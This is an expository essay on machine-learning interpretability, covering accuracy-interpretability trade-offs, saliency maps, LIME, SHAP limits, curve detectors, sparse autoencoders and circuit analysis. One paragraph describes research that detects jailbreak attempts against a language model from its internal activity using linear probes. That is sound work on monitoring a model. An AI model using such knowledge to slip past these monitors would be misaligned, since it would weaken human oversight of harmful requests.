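Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, and exclusive-or shows why this matters. Infinitely many networks compute it, since a network's weights can change slightly without changing its answers. But these networks all give the same answers, and no logistic regression gets more than three of the four cases right.

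Semenova and colleagues therefore give a second set of conditions, under which a large Rashomon set does imply that an accurate simple model exists. The measure of error must change smoothly as the model changes, and every complex model must have a simple model near it. For exclusive-or, the second condition fails if the simple models are logistic regressions, but holds if they include small decision trees.

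Even if a good simple model exists, someone has to find it with limited data. Suppose that some simple model's error on future cases is within γ of the best complex model's. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the lowest training error among the simple models is at most

(best complex model's error on future cases) + γ + √(log(1/ε)/2n)

where n is the number of training cases and each error counts as 1. If γ is one percentage point and ε is 1%, the total allowance is about 2.5 points with 10,000 cases. With the 155 patients in Breiman's hepatitis data it is about 13 points, too much to be reassuring.

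Nobody can check the assumption about γ directly, because it concerns future cases. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking it indirectly, by seeing whether many different kinds of algorithm perform about equally well on the data. The StatLog results suggest that this check is useful but easy to misread. On the diabetes data, most algorithms had similar error rates and logistic regression had the lowest, as the theory would suggest. On the shuttle data, error rates ranged from 0.01% to 6.72%, but a tree with nine leaves was almost perfect. Similar performance across algorithms is therefore a reason to look for a simple model, but an accurate one may exist even when performance varies widely.

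### Images, speech and text

The argument is much weaker when the individual inputs have no meaning. If someone writes a 7 slightly further to the left, most of its pixels change but it is still a 7. No short rule about the brightness of particular pixels can allow for this. Speech recordings have the same problem because a word can begin at any moment and at any pitch.

StatLog's digits originally had 256 pixels each. Linear discriminant analysis on all 256 had an error rate of 7.4%, while a network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.9% in a separate study. The same study included a linear method with selected products of pixels as extra inputs, and its error rate was 2.2%. This nearly closed the gap, but few people would find the product of two pixels' brightness easier to interpret than a hidden unit.

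Words do have meanings, but one word can change the effect of another. Suppose that a program classifies reviews by adding a weight for each word to a constant b. "Good" should count as favorable and "not good" as unfavorable, so b + good > 0 and b + good + not < 0, which means the weight on "not" must be negative. But "bad" should count as unfavorable and "not bad" as favorable, which means the same weight must be positive. The program could treat each pair of words as a separate input, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has almost 50 million pairs, and longer phrases would need more. Deep networks now dominate all three kinds of data.

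Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that people can still build some interpretability into the network. One design adds a layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The network uses these similarities to classify the picture, so they are not an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But ordinary hidden layers still determine what counts as similar, so a person can see which two throats the network matched without knowing whether it matched their color, their texture or the lighting.

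### Are linear models really easier to understand?

Lipton also doubts that linear models are always easier to explain than deep networks, as the supposed trade-off assumes. A linear model fails Lipton's tests for interpretability if it has too many inputs or heavily engineered ones. It often needs engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a deep network, which can start from raw data that people recognize.

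A second version of StatLog's digits fits this description. It replaces the pixels with 40 inputs, each a weighted sum of all 256 pixels. Logistic regression had an error of 5.1% and the network had 4.9%, so the linear model was practically as accurate. But it had several hundred weights, all on inputs that mean nothing to a reader, so choosing it over the network would have gained very little in interpretability.

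Linear models can mislead even with two familiar inputs, if the inputs are correlated. Suppose that a researcher uses cell size and cell shape to predict cancer, with all the variables on a standard scale. Let r1 and r2 be the correlations of size and shape with cancer, and c their correlation with each other. The weights that fit best are

w1 = (r1 − c × r2)/(1 − c^2)

w2 = (r2 − c × r1)/(1 − c^2)

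(Linear discriminant analysis with two classes gives weights in the same proportions.) If c is 0.95, two hypothetical samples of patients might give these results:

| | Correlation of size with cancer | Correlation of shape with cancer | Weight on size | Weight on shape | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.79 | −0.21 | 36.4% |
| Sample B | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.21 | +0.79 | 36.4% |

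The correlations hardly differ between the samples, but both weights change sign. A reader of the first model would think that irregular shape was a sign of health, and a reader of the second would think the same of irregular size. Yet each model fits its own sample as well as a linear model can, and in both samples each feature on its own is clearly correlated with cancer.

As in Lipton's vaccination example, each weight still describes its own model correctly. A patient who asked how the first model reached its answer could get a complete account, but not a reason that would make sense to a doctor.

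Rudin's idea of an interpretable model includes restrictions based on knowledge of the subject. One such restriction, not allowing negative weights, would help here. The best model for the first sample would then give size a weight of 0.60 and ignore shape. It would explain 36.0% of the variation, compared with 36.4% without the restriction. A doctor could accept this model but would be wrong to infer from it that shape doesn't matter.

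The same caution applies to Hand's results. The satellite data have 36 inputs, four measurements for each of nine neighboring pixels, with an average correlation of about 0.6. A linear classifier for these data is simple to a statistician, but its weights are likely to be as unstable as the ones above.

### Where the trade-off is real

For tables of meaningful inputs, such as medical findings or credit records, a simple model is often only slightly less accurate than a complex one, and sometimes just as accurate. On Hand's seven datasets that did not come from images, the simple model made between zero and 24 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than the best published result. These figures are from 2006, and researchers have since improved both black boxes and interpretable models for tables, so the gaps may be different now. The additive models that Caruana's team tried on pneumonia data in 2015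 did slightly better than a random forest.

How much accuracy a simple model loses also depends on the kind of model. Logistic regression would have been a poor choice for the shuttle data, but a small tree would have been an excellent one. Friedman thought newer methods had the clearest advantage in science and engineering, where the boundaries between classes are often complex.

For raw images, speech and text, there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On the digits, a linear method made 55 more mistakes per 1,000 than a small network, and people could close the gap only by giving the linear method inputs that were themselves hard to interpret. A network that compares parts of pictures may be as accurate as an ordinary network, but it is only partly interpretable.

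An organization can train both kinds of model on its own data and compare them, rather than rely on averages like these. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. Building a good interpretable model takes time and expertise, so a company that wanted to sell its black box could make a halfhearted attempt and report a large gap in accuracy. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. That deterrent would work best if outsiders could get the data and try to build a better interpretable model.

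## Do methods for looking inside deep networks succeed where the earlier ones failed?

On large collections of photographs, black boxes really were much more accurate than readable models. In the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, a deep network had an error rate of 16.4% and the runner-up had 26.1%, according to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The winner was a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image.

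Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a similar network on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. A decision tree with yes-or-no tests would need at least 999 tests to have a leaf for every class, so it could not be small. Reading the network's weights was also impractical, because the last layer alone had about 4.1 million, some 220 times as many as all of NETtalk, and the inputs were pixels, which mean little individually.

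The best-known methods for explaining such networks extend older ideas:

| Newer method | Older counterpart | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Sensitivity analysis | A score for every pixel of one image |
| LIME | TREPAN and other pedagogical methods | A simple model of the network's answers near one case, instead of everywhere |
| Circuits | Studies of hidden units | Researchers trace connections through several layers and test them by changing them |

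### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but if the image changes only very slightly, the score changes almost as if it were. The slope of the score with respect to each pixel then takes the place of the weight. Making a map takes four steps:

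1. Run the image through the network and pick a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Use back-propagation to calculate the slope of that score with respect to each pixel's red, green and blue values. The weights stay fixed.
3. For each pixel, keep the largest of the three slopes, ignoring its sign.
4. Display the results as a picture in which brighter pixels have larger slopes.

Saliency maps are quick to make and tend to be bright where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 contest, with a network trained only on class labels, and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, trained on more than class labels, had 29.9%. But locating a dog in a picture doesn't explain why the network classified it as a husky rather than a wolf.

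Slopes can miss an input that matters, as in the exclusive-or network. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the map is dark at x, although reducing x to zero would lower the score to 0.

One remedy is to make larger changes to the input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* describes covering parts of an image and recording how the output changes. Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies this average by the total change in the input. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so x gets a score of 1.

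### Maps that ignored the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made new maps after each step. A map that explains the trained network should look very different once the weights are random.

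Plain slope maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the slopes at the last convolutional layer. But maps from guided back-propagation hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. This method calculates slopes in the usual way, except that it sets negative values to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a network.

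With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once. The outline persists because the method multiplies by the input. On a handwritten digit with a black background, the background pixels are zero and so are their scores, whatever the network's weights are. The digit therefore stands out even if the network has learned nothing about digits.

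In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided back-propagation still highlighted most of the digit, and its maps looked plausible.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the images. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided back-propagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed clearly from those it produced for a random network. With a single object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight many of the same pixels, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of failure than it first appeared.

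The randomization test is therefore more useful for raising doubts about a map than for resolving them. A map that passes depends on the network's weights but may still be incorrect. Researchers still use the test as a minimum check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a network designed to be interpretable.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one decision by fitting a simple model to the classifier's answers on similar cases. For an image, it works as follows:

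1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches grayed out.
3. Have the network classify every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's answers from which patches are visible, using only a few patches, such as ten.

LIME presents the patches with the largest positive weights as its explanation. When a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

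Like TREPAN, LIME needs only the network's outputs. Its model can stay short because it has to match the network only near one image, whereas TREPAN's tree has to cover every case. LIME's invented cases can be as unrealistic as TREPAN's, because they are photographs with parts grayed out.

A LIME explanation also depends on how much the fit counts altered copies that are less like the original image. Suppose a network recognizes a zebra if it can see either the head or the body, and both are visible. Graying out one patch changes nothing, but graying out both changes the answer to no. If all four combinations count equally, the best linear model gives each patch a weight of 0.5. If each grayed-out patch cuts a copy's importance by a factor of ten, the weights fall to about 0.09. Neither model shows that one patch alone is enough. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that several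 choices made in fitting a LIME explanation make it uncertain.

LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. The explanations showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class. A second classifier, trained without many of these cues, was right on only 88.6% of held-out posts. But on pages from religious and atheist websites it scored 69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the first. After reading explanations of a few posts, people with no training in machine learning usually picked the second classifier as the better one, despite its lower test accuracy.

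In the husky experiment, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the deliberately bad classifier before seeing explanations, and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. These results are encouraging, but all the students had taken a course in machine learning, and snow is easier to recognize as a false cue than most.

### The same score for opposite behavior

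SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, is complete and linear, as is integrated gradients. Completeness means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for some baseline cases. Linearity means that if a model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's score depends only on its own contribution.

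These properties sound desirable, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with both of them can be no better than guessing at predicting what happens when an input changes. The reason is easiest to see with one input. Suppose that an applicant has x = 1, the baseline is x = 0, and two lenders' models give these probabilities of approval:

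| | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 1.1 | Score for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.50 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.50 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at x = 1 minus the output at x = 0, which is 0.50 for both models. Yet a small increase in x helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any score and any behavior near the case being explained, there is a model with both. This holds if the models under consideration include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. A test that uses only the score therefore cannot guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

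This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on eight real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output, and at detecting which inputs the output was sensitive to. On simple tabular data, plain slopes and LIME could do better. On images, every method did about as badly as guessing, although these tests treated each pixel as a separate input, and few people need to know the effect of a single pixel.

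*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on changed inputs. For example, a single run answers the applicant's question about x = 1.1.

### Curve detectors

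Saliency maps and LIME don't show what the hidden units do. Around 2020, a group that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah went back to studying hidden units in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. They looked for circuits, and their most thorough example was a set of ten units in one layer.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues claim that these units detect curves, each in a different orientation. They say the units respond to curves themselves and not to something that merely accompanies them, that color and brightness hardly affect their response, and that the units have no other important function. InceptionV1 was trained only to classify photographs, not to find curves.

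Cammarata and colleagues used several methods to test whether certain units detect curves. A program that searched for images that maximized a unit's activity always produced curves, even when it was rewarded for variety. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated a particular unit, and the images that activated it most strongly were nearly all curves. Weak activity was harder to interpret. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only about 55% of the unit's total activity. The team attributes the rest to labeling errors and noise. This is plausible because many of the other images turned out to contain faint curves, but the unit could also have some other function.

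Drawings gave the clearest evidence that the units detect curves. Simple curves raised a unit's activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and as a curve rotated, one unit became less active while the next became more active. However, barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the activity by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the units only approximately.

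In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021), the group worked out how earlier units that detect lines and edges combine into curve detectors, then tested this account by using it to write the weights of a small network by hand. The new units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the originals did, though they were not robust to color and texture. This is a demanding test, because detectors based on a misunderstanding of the mechanism would probably not have worked. It is not a proof, since different weights can compute the same function, but the design came from studying the original weights.

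A person who looks for curves may also be too ready to find them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes 15 units in InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. Nobody was looking for these units, which suggests that researchers were not only finding features they already had in mind. But even a complete account of ten curve detectors doesn't explain why InceptionV1 assigned a photograph to one breed of dog and not another.

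### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many units respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose that two units have to represent features A, B and C. The network can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activities by that feature's direction and adds the results:

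| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, less well with two, and not at all with three. It is worthwhile if features seldom occur together. But a person studying unit 1 can't give it a simple name, because A raises its activity and both B and C lower it.

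A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It takes the list of activities x from a layer of the original network and learns to reproduce it from a larger set of hidden units h, few of which are active at once:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Dh + c

Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of h. In the example, three hidden units could each learn one of the directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the orientations that the known units covered. The method also split some units with several meanings into simpler features.

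It is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found the features a network uses, because nobody has a list of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. So reconstructing activations well is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, much as matching a network's outputs is weak evidence about how the network produces them.

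In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a language model from the model's internal activity. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The simplest method was a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the activities of the model's units as inputs. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks.

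The probe shows that the activities contain information about harmful intent, but not whether the model uses it. The probe's many weights are also no easier to read than those of any other large linear model. Sparse autoencoders helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could find false cues about as well with simpler methods.

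The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By December, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, was describing the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks where it could measure success. Separating features may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's ordinary units gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and traced circuits directly in those units.

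### Attribution graphs

A language model is also a classifier, since it chooses the next word from a fixed vocabulary. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such choices in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's own units. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer, then removed the parts that contributed little. "Error nodes" in the graph represent what the replacement failed to reproduce.

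For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for "Dallas" to features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Another path went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated those for "California". The model then produced "Sacramento".

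This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the graph predicted the result of an experiment on the original model. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A lender with that success rate would leave about three in four rejected applicants without an explanation. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

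### Several circuits for one answer

Méloux and colleagues found that their exclusive-or networks contained many circuits that gave the right answers. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several different algorithms matched the network's computation perfectly, and a single algorithm could match in several places. These networks were tiny, so people could hope that the ambiguity would disappear in larger ones.

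*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior, under some assumptions, including that contributions add up at least approximately. If a decision depends on the sum of many small contributions, different selections of them can add up to nearly the same total. With 20 contributions, each between 0 and 1, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten but only 10,001 possible totals when rounded to three decimals, so at least 19 selections must have the same rounded total. The number of selections grows very quickly with the size of the network.

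The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 units changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried similar questions on three other models, all of them small, and chose 12 units for each question. Yavuz then set those units to the activity they had when the model answered only the first step, such as who the film's main character is. This made the model prefer the wrong answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to random units never did.

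Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few units were usually enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common each changed it. Someone who found only one of the two could have presented it as the explanation. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of units can affect an answer without explaining it. Setting 12 units to zero made a model noticeably less sure of the capitals of countries, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But those 12 units were about equally active for every question, and copying their activity from one question to another changed nothing. They seem to support answering in general and carry no detectable information about a specific answer, such as Paris. The models tested had at most 1.7 billion weights, so larger ones may behave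 differently.

Removing most of a network's weights doesn't necessarily make the circuits found in it consistent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined a language model in which only 3.7 million of 110 million weights were nonzero. Different wordings of the same task still led to circuits with little overlap.

### Circuits that correct an image classifier

The best recent evidence for circuits comes from changing what classifiers do. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, studied vision transformers, a newer kind of deep image classifier. For each class, they paired photographs with copies in which a program had removed the object and filled the gap with background. They then replaced the signal in each of the network's connections in turn with the signal from the altered copy, and dropped the connection if the score hardly changed.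 The remaining connections formed the circuit, which preserved the network's accuracy on the class with up to ten times fewer connections than earlier methods needed.

Żukowska and colleagues also studied CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Adding misleading words to a picture can make CLIP classify it by the words instead of the object, much as the horse classifier relied on a source tag. They found a circuit that carried the words' influence, and suppressing it protected CLIP against such misleading text. A heatmap can suggest that a classifier relies on writing, but this circuit also showed where to intervene. It is still a list of connections, however, without a description of what each one contributes.

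Circuits in image classifiers can also change when researchers swap a few of the example pictures. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with this by repeatedly deleting a random selection of the pictures, finding a circuit each time, and keeping only the units that appear consistently. Suppose each picture has a 90% chance of being deleted. If someone swaps five pictures, there is a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance that all five are deleted, in which case the swap makes no difference. The swap can therefore change how often a unit appears by at most 41 percentage points. A unit that appeared 95% of the time would still appear more than half the time.

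The stable circuits were smaller and often more accurate, especially on unusual images. The one for "African crocodile" kept units for teeth and dropped units that responded to birds. This is an improvement for someone who wants to know how to recognize a crocodile. But if the network uses birds as a cue in some photographs, an explanation that omits them is less faithful, and a person checking the network would want to know about them. Zhou's distinction between a better classifier and an explanation of the existing one applies here too.

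### Old obstacles in larger networks

Some of the difficulties of the 1990s have eased. Thrun objected to rules about single units because a network may spread each concept over many of them. Researchers can now look for directions across units, although they can't yet be sure of finding the right ones. The length of an explanation is less of a problem when it covers only one decision, since ten patches of one photograph don't have to explain how the network classifies every other photograph. Researchers also often test their account of the hidden units by changing those units, which gives stronger evidence than finding that a pattern of weights resembles what human listeners reported.

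Interactions between inputs are still easy to miss. A LIME weight for the zebra's head doesn't show that the head's effect depends on the body, just as Garson's measure didn't reveal the rule in the exclusive-or network. Many explanations still fit the same network equally well, and larger networks have more such explanations. Computing exact explanations remains intractable in the worst case, and people still have to decide what to call a feature and whether the name fits.

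Someone who already suspects a cue can avoid most of these problems by changing the input and checking whether the network's answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag. This test works on a network of any size. Saliency maps, LIME and circuits are most useful when nobody yet knows which cue to suspect.
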